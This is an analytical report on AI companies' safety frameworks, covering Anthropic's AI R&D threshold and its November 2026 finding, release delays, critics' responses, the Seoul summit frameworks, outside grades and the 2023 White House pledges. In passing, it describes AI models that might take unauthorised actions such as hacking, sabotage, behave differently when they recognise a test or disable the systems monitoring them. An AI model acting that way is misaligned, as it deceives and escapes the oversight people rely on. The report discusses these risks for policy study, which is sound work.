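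Anthropic points out that doubling researchers' productivity does not necessarily double the rate of progress. By its figures, methods normally improve threefold a year and the supply of chips grows threefold, for a total gain of ninefold. If AI made researchers twice as productive and they fit two years of better methods into one, methods would improve ninefold, but the supply of chips would still grow only threefold. The total gain would be 27-fold, or one and a half years of normal progress. Doubling the rate of progress would require an 81-fold gain. With the same chips, researchers would have to improve methods 27-fold, which normally takes three years. They would probably gain less from doubled productivity than in this example, since they also need computing time for their experiments.

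### How the definition changed

Anthropic added a threshold for AI research in October 2024, for models that could significantly advance AI development. In March 2025 it split this into a lower threshold, for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, and a higher one, for models that could dramatically accelerate progress. Once a model crossed the lower threshold, Anthropic had to write a case identifying the main risks from a misaligned model and explaining how it had reduced them.

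On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 was below the lower threshold. It also admitted that confidently ruling out that a model had reached the threshold was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. To avoid relying on that judgement alone, it published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised to do for any model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. Two weeks later it published version 3.0 of the policy, which no longer included the lower threshold.

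Version 3.0 described the remaining threshold as compressing two years of AI progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Some readers thought this could refer to researchers' productivity, so in April Anthropic specified that it meant progress in capabilities. In July, version 3.4 clarified that the threshold is not met if AI tools greatly speed up research but other sources of progress decline, leaving the overall pace unchanged. Anthropic acknowledged that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

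Each change had a reason, and the July change follows from the aim of catching the start of runaway progress. But the policy now provides only a late warning, because a company could hand most of its research to AI and remain below the threshold as long as progress did not double. Anthropic noted in the policy that earlier or more easily measured thresholds with lighter measures might be sensible, but version 3.4 contains none.

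### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's public position changed considerably between August and November. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compared successive versions of the company's share-offering papers with its safety documents.

| Date in 2026 | Document | Anthropic's position |
|---|---|---|
| August | Risk Report | Leading indicators suggested an acceleration of less than a factor of two |
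| 26 October | Original share-offering papers | It might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards |
| 2 November | First amendment | It "may imminently meet" the threshold, had noticed an earlier acceleration only afterwards, and had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold |
| 9 November | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | It did not consider this model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
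| 10 November | Second amendment | It had met the threshold |

The last two entries are compatible because the system card concerned one model, while Anthropic based the finding of 10 November on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". The policy lets the company count a doubling it expects as well as one it has observed. This provision is sensible because faster progress shows up in benchmark scores only after the research that produced it is finished, so a company that waited for the scores would act late.

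METR had already questioned the August estimate in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November. It agreed that catastrophic risks from the models in use on 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, METR calculated from the private version of the report that progress had accelerated by a factor of 1.97, and thought the public version understated the acceleration. In the policy's example, this would mean a 76-fold yearly gain, short of the required 81-fold. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic still leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by July.

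On the same day, METR published a second study, based on about 11 weeks of internal data and interviews with staff. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the range around that estimate as roughly 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace, and adds that METR thought AI probably caused most of the acceleration. In the policy's example, that range would mean a yearly gain of anywhere from 17-fold to 729-fold. Because the range extends to both sides of the threshold of exactly two times, measurement alone could not settle whether Anthropic had crossed it.

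Outsiders are less able to judge. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR's researchers found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could speed up other developers. This is a reasonable concern, since publishing how to accelerate AI research could help cause the problem. But the redactions also covered forecasts for future models, and Anthropic based its finding of 10 November partly on what it expected from such models.

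Anthropic also disclosed the finding in an unusual place, its share prospectus. Two days later, Zinner could find no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. The prospectus may have been more up to date because investors can sue over a misleading one, whereas nobody can sue merely because a company is slow to update a voluntary safety page.

Shortly before Anthropic's shares were due to start trading on 19 November, the Financial Times reported that the company had activated part of its Responsible Scaling Policy. *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an article on the Swedish news site Techkoll, repeats the report and links it to the changed wording in the share-offering papers. That link is probably right, but "activated" suggests more than the policy provides for. Version 3.4 has no graded level for AI research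 that Anthropic could switch on, as it did with ASL-3 for Opus 4. When Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December, it still listed version 3.4 as current, so the reported activation had not involved new rules.

### What the finding required

At this threshold, Williams and Freund explain, Anthropic commits to pursuing the relevant goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap. The policy lists ambitious security research; central records of all critical AI development, which AI systems search for threats; systematic tests of Claude's alignment; and an internal search for jailbreaks that outperforms the bug bounty. Anthropic must also report on all of this in its Risk Reports, subject to review by at least one disinterested outside expert.

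Anthropic had completed part of this list by November. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* lists the jailbreak goal as complete, but the central records were not due until January 2027. The records may be the most important item. Anthropic warned investors that, as AI takes over more of its work, the company could lose sight of some processes in ways that make them hard for people to understand and control, and the records are meant to help the company watch for this. The announcement that it had met the threshold came about seven weeks before the records were due. This did not break the policy, which doesn't require the measures to be ready when the company meets the threshold.

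The policy is less clear about outside review. Anthropic must get a full external review when a Risk Report covers a model that has crossed the research threshold and leaves out information that readers would need to judge the risk. But the November finding was about future models and the overall pace, and the company had just said Mythos 5.2 was below the threshold. On a narrow reading, Anthropic could have met the threshold without yet having a model that triggers this review. METR's review of the August report shows Anthropic is willing to go further than it has to, but an explicit rule would be better.

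Under version 2.2, Anthropic would have had to pause training at this threshold, or invoke its escape clause, unless its security was at least strong enough to stop state-backed hackers. It reported meeting the threshold less than nine months after it dropped that rule. The two definitions of the threshold are not identical, and the old policy might have made the company more reluctant to announce that it had met it, but the February rewrite seems to have removed the requirement shortly before it would have applied.

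### Amodei's two essays

Amodei had been calling for slower progress since September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer and that companies had to slow down so that work on the risks could keep up. He suggested that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that democratic governments and the industry jointly govern the pace of development, and that the United States seek agreement with China on safety while keeping its export controls. Anthropic committed itself only to the first of these steps.

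In his second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed principles for legislation and described what Anthropic was doing voluntarily in the meantime. He still thought that stopping AI development was neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might get ahead and he expected great benefits from the technology. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

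Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei on two restrictions. Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models, delaying some launches, because its misuse classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". It had also limited internal use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring and controls. Johnson adds that, without better safeguards, criminals would be more likely to misuse the model, and the model would be more likely to take unauthorised actions such as hacking.

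Johnson writes that a single model was paused, but Amodei and Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, both refer to "models". The delay gives researchers six more weeks, until 11 January 2027 if counted from the announcement. Amodei said that Anthropic could extend it "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". This condition depends on the company's own judgement, so it is harder for outsiders to check than a minimum score for the classifiers would have been.

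Under a third measure, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. The company calls this an experiment. This waiting period may be the "training delay" in the title of Lotz (2026), *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, since the other two restrictions are about releasing and using models.

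### A rule or a choice

Amodei attributed the release delay to weak misuse filters, although it came less than three weeks after the finding on AI research. The company's plan for the research threshold doesn't include holding back releases. Better filters do little to slow down AI research inside the company. The limits on internal use and the 14-day wait address that risk better, but the policy required neither.

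The policy's rules on filters don't seem to have required the delay either. Anthropic has promised to keep its filters against chemical and biological weapons at least as robust as the first Constitutional Classifiers. Amodei said only that the filters were not good enough for more capable models, which is a higher standard than the written one. Hacking may have been the main concern, but the policy had no threshold for it because Anthropic removed cyberattacks from its list of risks in February.

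The policy's two promises to delay that depend on competitors do not appear to have applied. One requires Anthropic to have a clear lead, which it could hardly have shown with OpenAI's Astra models on the market. The other requires strong evidence that every rival with such a model is careful. The closest written basis for the delay is Anthropic's statement, added in April, that it "would strongly consider" pausing in other cases. Its leaders were therefore free to delay the models, and could have released them a week later without breaking the policy.

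Anthropic had made a similar choice in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview. It gave the model only to a limited group of organisations, for defensive security work, because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. No threshold in Anthropic's policy covered that ability at the time. The company recorded two revisions on its policy page that month, but no decision about Mythos Preview. The April decision was about who should have the model, while in November the company postponed general release until it had better filters. OpenAI faced much the same danger with Astra and, although it had a written threshold for that danger, also began by limiting the most advanced cybersecurity work to a small group.

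These decisions support Karnofsky's view that a company can hold back a model without having promised to. But they are fairly weak evidence that a company would accept a large loss. Amodei called the delays costly, and they may have been, but Anthropic had released Mythos 5.2 about three weeks before he announced them, so customers already had a new model. A six-week delay after a launch is also much shorter than the pause of several years that Karnofsky thought the old security rules might require.

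Amodei's own proposal for the law is stricter. According to Johnson, he considered two ways to slow AI development: limiting the computing power used for AI research, and blocking the training and release of new models until suitable safeguards exist. He preferred the block because it gives companies a reason to build safer technology. The block resembles the conditional commitment that Anthropic gave up in February, but it would bind every developer. That fits the company's argument that one developer should not have to pause alone, but it also means that he wants governments to provide an incentive that Anthropic's own policy no longer provides.

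### The critics and Anthropic's answer

The most prominent criticism came before Amodei announced the delay. On 18 November, the day before trading was due to begin, well-known scientists, lawyers and technology executives published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. They accused Anthropic of warning about recursive self-improvement while racing to achieve it first, and of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges", and concluded that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". The signatories include the economist Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the mathematician Peter Scholze. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, announced in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) that it had joined them.

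The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on extreme risks from technology, criticized Anthropic in *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026). Its chair, Max Tegmark, called Anthropic the "most guilty" of the AI companies and accused it of presenting self-improving AI to investors as a competitive advantage. Its president, Anthony Aguirre, called on the company to stop pursuing such AI at once and to push for laws that would make its competitors stop too. The institute understated its case by quoting Anthropic's statement that it "may imminently meet" its threshold, which the company had by then replaced with a statement that it had met the threshold.

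The institute is right that Anthropic gave up its general promise to pause and removed its threshold for entry-level AI research work. The word "quietly" is less fair to the February rewrite, which the company announced and explained at length. It better fits the 2024 escape clause, which Anthropic put in a footnote, and perhaps the November finding, which investors could read in the share-offering papers before it appeared on the safety pages.

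The essay of 30 November did not satisfy sceptics such as Häggström (2026), whose *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* concentrates on the 14-day wait. He had earlier compared Amodei's position to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the edge of a canyon, and now thinks slowing to 85 would have been more accurate. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that reaching extremely powerful AI would take six more generations of Claude once self-improvement takes off. Six 14-day waits would delay its arrival by at most 84 days, and the delay could be shorter because researchers could keep using the previous model during each wait. Amodei himself called the wait a first small step. It could give the company time to find problems in a model before relying on it for research, but it would not slow development much.

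Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, has a more general objection. Amodei argues that Anthropic starts a "race to the top", in which rivals copy its good practices to attract staff and customers. Mowshowitz, who writes the blog *Don't Worry About the Vase*, accepts that this happens, but points out that a leading company also draws its rivals into a faster race towards superintelligence. If even the best current practices are inadequate, as he believes, spreading them does not justify speeding up that race. He also notes Amodei's concession that a company can still improve the industry's standards from second place, which weakens the case for staying in front.

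Anthropic does not appear to have replied directly to the statement or the institute. Amodei answered the same charge, without conceding it, in an essay published 12 days later. He admitted that leading the field also accelerates it, and that Anthropic had handled this tension imperfectly and made many mistakes. But he maintained that Anthropic's record supports its strategy, because the company had several times given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for its mission. The delay is his most recent example. A better test of his claim will come in January, when Anthropic has to decide whether the filters are good enough.

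## The frameworks that companies promised at the Seoul summit

Anthropic and OpenAI wrote their first frameworks on their own initiative. On 21 May 2024, at an AI summit in Seoul, they and fourteen other organisations promised the British and South Korean governments that each would publish one. The deadline was the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. Most of the sixteen organisations published something, but some of the documents commit a company to much more than others.

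### What the signatories agreed to

AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) archives the full text. Each company promised to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately reduced. It would explain how it chose them, give examples of intolerable situations, and take advice from trusted bodies such as its home government where appropriate. It would also describe the safeguards that would keep risks below the thresholds, and what it would do if a model reached one. Companies could define thresholds by a model's abilities, by estimated risk or in other ways, as long as somebody could assess whether a model had breached them.

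In their strictest promise, the companies committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. They made no exception for cases where a competitor had weaker safeguards, so the promise is stricter than Anthropic's policy became in October 2024 or OpenAI's in April 2025, which both let the company lower its own safeguards in such cases. The signatories wrote that their approaches might evolve and that they would explain the changes publicly. This most naturally means that a company may change how it keeps risks below its thresholds, but may not go ahead if it can't keep them there.

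The promise was still easy to meet formally, because each company chose its own thresholds and could set them at a level of danger that no model would reach for years. The agreement did not appoint anyone to check compliance and set no penalty for breaking the promise. Companies could also withhold information if publishing it would increase the risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit.

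### Who published and who did not

Four more companies joined after the summit. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists what all twenty had produced by early 2025.

| Early 2025 | Signed in Seoul | Joined later |
|---|---|---|
| Framework published | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI | Magic, Nvidia |
| Draft published | xAI | – |
| Something narrower | IBM (a summary of its existing practices), Samsung (a framework for AI on its devices) | – |
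| No framework | Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI | 01.AI, Minimax |

The deadline probably had some effect. METR compared three policies in August 2024 and twelve the following March (METR, 2025). xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, dated its draft the day the Paris summit opened.

That draft met the deadline only in form, because xAI (2025) expected it to apply to models that the company had not yet begun to develop, which left out every version of Grok then available. xAI promised an update within three months, but the finished *Risk Management Framework* (2025) is dated 20 August, more than three months after the update was due.

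On 19 February 2025, The Midas Project, a watchdog group, judged that most of the original sixteen companies had not fully kept their promise. Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025) names xAI, Mistral and Meta among them, although Meta had published a framework.

METR still counted the same twelve policies in December 2025, so the companies without a framework had not published one that year. Mistral, the leading European developer, and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had no framework in the summer of 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

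### What the twelve documents contain

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) records which of nine elements appear in each policy.

| Element | Policies that include it | Missing from |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on release, accountability, and a procedure for updates | 12 | – |
| Security for model weights | 11 | Naver |
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Cohere, Naver, Nvidia |
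| Conditions for halting release | 9 | Cohere, Magic, Nvidia |
| Timing of tests | 9 | Cohere, Nvidia, xAI |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |
| Efforts to draw out a model's full abilities in tests | 7 | Cohere, Magic, Naver, Nvidia, xAI |

All the signatories promised not to develop or deploy a model that was too dangerous. But only six of the twelve companies wrote conditions for halting both development and deployment: Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Amazon, Naver and xAI covered only deployment, Magic and Nvidia covered only development, and Cohere covered neither. METR recorded whether each element was present but not how strong it was, so even the six may have promised little. Several companies have since rewritten their policies.

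### Google DeepMind's critical capability levels

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. Each describes the minimum capability a model needs to cause severe harm by a particular route if nobody adds protections. In its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the level for cyberattacks if it gives "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks" to raise the expected harm to a severe degree. "Uplift" is help beyond what an attacker could get without generative AI. The company does not say how much help is sufficient or how much harm is severe.

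Before the first general release of a new frontier model, staff run early-warning evaluations to test how close the model is to each critical level. They give it the kinds of tools and extra computing power that a capable user might add. They compare the results with an alert threshold, which the company sets slightly below the critical level so that no model crosses that level before the next full assessment.

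If a model passes the alert threshold, the company works out how close the model is to the critical level and draws up a response plan, which usually consists mainly of stronger protections. If the model is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable, the company may adjust the alert threshold instead. Once a model reaches the critical level, staff must write a safety case, and an internal governance body must accept the remaining risk before general release.

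Google released a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025. Tech Policy Press' *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* quotes the model card (a short technical report), in which Google stated that the model "has passed our early warning alert threshold" for cyberattacks. Tests had shown a notable improvement in the model's help with major attacks, of a kind that could cut the resources an attacker needs to a tenth or less. Passing the alert threshold is a much weaker finding than reaching the critical level, and it does not stop a release. Google must respond, but the current rules let it do so by either strengthening its filters or raising the alert threshold, so an outsider who knows only about the alert can't tell whether the model became safer.

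Google DeepMind has revised the framework three times. It said version 3.0, from September 2025, sharpened the definitions to pick out the threats that need the strictest treatment. Version 3.1, from April 2026, added "tracked" levels for harm that is significant but not severe, and raised the recommended security for models that reach the critical levels for weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation. The new standard is RAND's SL2 with extra measures against insiders and well-resourced criminal groups. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard, by contrast, has not covered insiders with access to the weights since May 2025.

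For AI research, Google DeepMind uses two critical levels. A model reaches the lower one if the company has used it to speed up AI progress "substantially" compared with historical rates. Anthropic requires a doubling, which has been hard to measure but gives METR a number to compare with its estimate. A model reaches Google DeepMind's higher level if it can replace, at about the same cost, any Google team that works on improving AI. Google DeepMind recommends SL4 security for this level but says the whole field would have to adopt it.

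Competitors' models also affect Google DeepMind's decisions. If another company already offers an equally capable model with weak safeguards, staff may conclude that releasing Google's model adds little risk. They may also judge the model's security adequate if it matches what others apply to similar models. Google DeepMind treats these comparisons as part of an ordinary risk assessment and doesn't promise to announce them, whereas OpenAI has to announce when it relaxes its requirements because of a rival.

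Google DeepMind still promises not to release a model whose remaining risk it finds unacceptable. But it requires safeguards against misuse only for external release, not for internal use or further development. Development depends on security, and security no worse than a competitor's may be enough. One of the experts who graded companies for the Future of Life Institute thought Google DeepMind had in effect voided its earlier commitments to pause, which is a little too strong given its promise about release.

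### Meta's catastrophic outcomes

Meta starts from the disasters it wants to prevent and works back to the abilities that could cause them. Its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* covers outcomes that are plausible, catastrophic, impossible with existing tools, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. One of them is "automated discovery and reliable exploitation of critical zero-day vulnerabilities in current popular software", if it leads to mass casualties or significant financial loss. For each outcome, Meta describes threat scenarios that testers can simulate. In the scenario for this one, a model finds and exploits flaws that would take a team of experts a month or more to find, and does so much more cheaply or quickly than anyone could without advanced AI.

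Meta rates a model by how far it would help somebody carry out such a scenario before any safeguards are added. The rating is High if releasing the model could "substantially contribute" to a scenario, and Critical if continuing to develop it could. Testers can measure against the month of expert work, but the final rating is still a matter of judgement because "substantially" has no definite measure.

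Meta tightened some parts of the framework in this second version and loosened others. The first version tested whether a model would "uniquely enable" a scenario, so a model didn't meet the test if an attacker could have used another tool. The new test is stricter in most cases, though Meta kept the old phrase in one part of its definition of Critical. Meta also added loss of control as a risk, including models that behave differently when they recognise a test or that disable the systems monitoring them. It now promises to publish a report with each major release that sets out its tests, its safeguards and its reasons for releasing the model.

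Meta's rule on stopping development became softer. In its *Frontier AI Framework (Version 1.1)*, Meta wrote "we will stop development" if a model reached the critical threshold and nobody could reduce the risk. The corresponding entry in the new version is headed "Develop with Mitigations". Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute counted this as backsliding. The difference in substance may be small, since Meta still says it will continue only once safeguards have reduced the risk to moderate or lower. But it is easier to hold a company to a promise to stop than to a promise to continue only under certain conditions, particularly when the company judges whether those conditions are met. Meta also limits the security it promises for a Critical model to what is technically feasible and "commercially practicable".

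### xAI's numbers and their removal

xAI took a different approach and set numerical limits. In xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), dated 30 December, it would release a model only if the model answered "less than 1 out of 20" restricted questions about biology and chemistry. The model also had to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a public test that compares what a model says when asked neutrally with what it says under pressure to lie.

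These limits are clear but poor measures of catastrophic risk. Suppose a model answers 4 percent of restricted questions, which is within the limit. If every rewording of a question had an independent 4 percent chance of success, a user who tried 20 versions would have about a 56 percent chance of getting at least one answer (1 − 0.96²⁰). Real attempts aren't independent, and a determined attacker would use a jailbreak rather than guess, but a low average rate of answers doesn't show that a model resists persistent misuse. Anthropic's tests of universal jailbreaks measure that risk more directly.

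The limit on dishonesty is weaker still, because a model could lie in 49 percent of MASK's test cases and pass. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, argues that MASK has "almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment risk". Lying under pressure is relevant to whether people can trust a model, but a model could be honest in such a test and still take dangerous actions as an agent.

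xAI had planned to add more limits. Instead, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), which took effect on 30 June, contains no numerical limits at all. The company will now go ahead only "if the systemic risks stemming from the model are determined to be acceptable". It refers to risk tiers and a safety margin without saying what they are.

The new version is broader in some ways. It applies this condition to development as well as release, which METR had not found in the earlier policy, and adds manipulation to the list of risks. xAI also became more worried about hacking. In December it had relied on its models' basic refusals because they tested below a human professional. By June it acknowledged that frontier models could already give meaningful help with planning and carrying out attacks. So xAI removed its only measurable limits while it thought the danger was growing.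 The company, now part of SpaceX, changed its name to SpaceXAI the following month.

### Cohere and the remaining companies

Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, concentrates on harms that customers might encounter in ordinary use. METR lists the risks Cohere covers as malicious use, such as malware and child sexual exploitation, and harmful outputs, such as "an illegal discriminatory outcome" or insecure code. Nvidia's framework also covers large-scale unlawful discrimination, but alongside cyberattacks, weapons and manipulation. A company whose models are well behind the leaders may do more good by preventing common harms than by planning for engineered pandemics. But Cohere promised in Seoul to publish a framework focused on severe risks, with thresholds, and METR found no capability thresholds in the one it published.

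Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, has the most precise threshold in METR's comparison. A model can reach its cyberattack threshold by cutting an expert attacker's cost of finding zero-days at least tenfold, or by giving a talented undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing power a substantial chance of breaking critical infrastructure. The undergraduate is close to the imagined attacker in Karnofsky's primer, and testers could design an experiment around that scenario.

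A model crosses Amazon's weapons threshold if it would let a non-expert "reliably produce and deploy" a weapon. Microsoft grades abilities from low to critical, and says it prefers qualitative thresholds because they are flexible while the science is young. It also stressed flexibility in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in February 2026, which it expects to revise significantly.

### SaferAI's scores

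Researchers at SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, graded all twelve frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They based 65 weighted criteria on practices in aviation, nuclear power, finance and other dangerous or heavily regulated industries. They scored each company on every criterion and gave a quotation and reasons for each of the 780 scores.

Under their ideal framework, a company first states how much risk it will accept, as a probability and a severity of harm. It then sets pairs of measurable thresholds, one for the danger from a model and one for the strength of the protections. If the model reaches the danger threshold, the protections must reach theirs, and if they can't, the company pauses. This adds a limit on risk and measurable thresholds for both danger and protections to the conditional commitment from METR's 2023 proposal.

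Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent and Cohere lowest with 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. The researchers also calculated a "peer ceiling" of 54 percent, the score a company would get if it matched the best of the twelve frameworks on every criterion.

| Dimension | What it covers | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | Finding known and unknown risks and modelling how they cause harm | 16% | 47% |
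| Risk analysis and evaluation | Setting an acceptable level of risk and measurable thresholds | 17% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | Safeguards, security and continued monitoring | 21% | 54% |
| Risk governance | Who decides, who challenges them and who audits the process | 20% | 75% |

Most companies scored close to zero on looking for risks that nobody has yet identified. They test for a fixed list of dangers, such as biological weapons and hacking, and have no procedure for noticing others. Every company scored below 25 percent on stating how much risk it would tolerate. Most described research they hoped to do on loss of control rather than protections they would use against it.

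Independent oversight was also weak. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was zero. Anthropic got 75 percent for its Responsible Scaling Officer, and Cohere, G42 and Microsoft got 25 percent each for mentioning a similar role. Seven companies scored zero on internal audit.

The scores measure what companies wrote, which may differ from what they do. A company that promised a great deal and ignored it would score higher than one with careful staff and a short document. The scores also depend partly on the graders' judgement, and they predate Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its framework.

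### Why vague promises are hard to check

Suppose a company promises to release a model only if the remaining risk is acceptable. If it releases the model, it has decided that the risk is acceptable, so critics can't use the release alone to show that it broke the promise. They can say that it judged badly, but to show that it acted in bad faith, they would need evidence that its own staff thought the risk was too high, and that evidence is usually inside the company.

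Outsiders can check a promise only if it ties a specific action to a result they can observe. The limit on MASK met this standard, since anyone with access to Grok could run the public test and see whether xAI should have held the model back. The limit on biology and chemistry questions did not fully meet it, because xAI used an internal set of questions. A checkable promise can still be a bad one, as the MASK limit was, but people can see that it is bad and argue for a better one.

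The SaferAI researchers found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" even for actions as important as pausing development. Many also promised to develop safeguards later, so nobody can judge in advance whether they will be good enough. It was often unclear who could make or veto the final decision.

Promises based on comparisons with competitors create another problem. If three companies each promise to be no less careful than their rivals and one weakens its filters, the other two can weaken theirs to match. All three will have kept their promises, but the public will have less protection. A fixed limit on risk would make the decline visible, which is one reason the researchers wanted companies to state one.

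Companies have a fair reason to avoid rigid wording. Anthropic found that some of its detailed rules from 2023 became outdated, and following an obsolete test takes effort that could go into safety. But a company can stay flexible by openly changing specific rules and giving its reasons, as the signatories promised to do, whereas a vague rule lets it change its practice without announcing anything.

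### Grades from the summer of 2026

A newer rating from the Future of Life Institute covers nine companies, based on evidence up to 3 June 2026. Seven outside experts graded the companies on six subjects, including their safety frameworks.

| Company | Grade for safety framework | Overall grade |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C |
| Meta | C- | D+ |
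| xAI | D | F |
| Z.ai | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- |
| DeepSeek | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F |

The experts read the evidence and gave letter grades without fixed weights, so their results depend more on opinion than SaferAI's do, and the two scales aren't directly comparable. Both exercises ranked Anthropic first, though the experts gave it only a C+ overall.

The experts graded xAI before it rewrote its framework in June, so the version they judged still had numerical limits. They thought those limits had little force because no procedure connected a breach to a decision about release. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud had no framework to grade, but got slightly more credit than DeepSeek and Mistral for having dedicated safety teams.

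The experts were most concerned about promises that companies had taken back. The institute concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped commitments to pause on their own, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors do. One expert thought Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The Seoul promise, which all four had signed, made no exception for careless rivals, so a company that makes its commitment depend on competitors is also moving away from that promise.

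### Whether a young field excuses low scores

The SaferAI researchers accept that low scores may be natural, because airlines and nuclear operators have had decades to learn from accidents. AI developers have to prepare for abilities that no model has yet shown, and some accidents could be too large to learn from. The researchers' results partly support this explanation. The peer ceiling is lowest for risk analysis, at 39 percent, as one would expect if nobody yet knows how to turn test results into a probability of catastrophe. Anthropic's trouble with its biological weapons tests is also consistent with this.

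The excuse is much weaker for governance, where the gap between the median and the peer ceiling is widest, at 55 percentage points. Appointing a risk officer, setting up an internal audit and specifying who can stop a release require no new science. Other industries have long done these things, and some AI companies already include them in their frameworks. A company that copied its peers' best practices in every area could score three times the median. Doing everything at once might be expensive, especially for a small developer, but the largest companies can't plausibly say they lack the staff for an audit.

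Some commitments have become vaguer as companies have learned more, and inexperience does not explain this either. Revising a threshold is reasonable when the evidence changes, and Google DeepMind lists its main changes at the end of its framework. In its June 2026 version, xAI neither lists its main changes nor gives a reason for dropping the numerical limits.

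## The White House pledges of 2023 and 2026

In July 2023, ten months before the Seoul promise, seven of these companies made eight voluntary commitments to President Biden's White House. The commitments covered more topics than the later safety frameworks, from theft of model weights to AI courses for students. They contained no capability thresholds, so a company was supposed to meet all eight regardless of what dangerous abilities its models had.

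### Eight promises to Biden

The first two promises concerned product safety. Companies would have their own staff and outside experts attack new models before release to test whether the models could help with weapons or hacking, control physical systems or copy themselves, and to check for bias. They would also share information with one another and with governments about risks and attempts to get round safeguards.

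Two more pledges concerned security. Companies would protect unreleased model weights by storing them securely, limiting access to staff whose jobs require it, and running a programme to detect insider threats. They would also reward outsiders who reported weaknesses in their systems.

The last four were meant to earn public trust. Companies would mark AI-made sound and images so that people could recognise them, and publish each model's abilities, limitations and test results. They would research risks to society, such as discrimination and loss of privacy. They would also support work on problems such as climate change and cancer, and help students, workers and citizens understand and benefit from AI.

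Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the White House pledges in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. At first the pledges applied only to models more powerful than GPT-4 and all others already released. Read literally, they did not cover a new model that only matched GPT-4. In September 2023 the White House changed the comparison to each company's own most advanced model.

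The document was three pages long. The promises, as quoted in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), contain no deadlines or measures of success. A company that promised to store its weights in "an appropriately secure environment" could decide for itself what was appropriate. The White House created no way to monitor companies and no penalty for doing nothing. The companies intended to keep the promises until regulations on the same issues came into force. President Trump later rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, but nobody cancelled the commitments.

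### Thirty yes-or-no questions

Wang and colleagues checked whether the sixteen companies had kept the eight promises by dividing them into 30 items, each based on a phrase from the original text. For example, the promise about weights became three items, and the promise about public reports became seven. A company got one point for each item that its own publications showed it had fulfilled, and none for the rest.

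The researchers had to interpret some phrases before scoring them. For example, the companies had promised to "empower" their trust and safety teams, which handle abuse of their products. A company got the point if it identified such a team and its documents indicated that the team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Only Google and Inflection got it.

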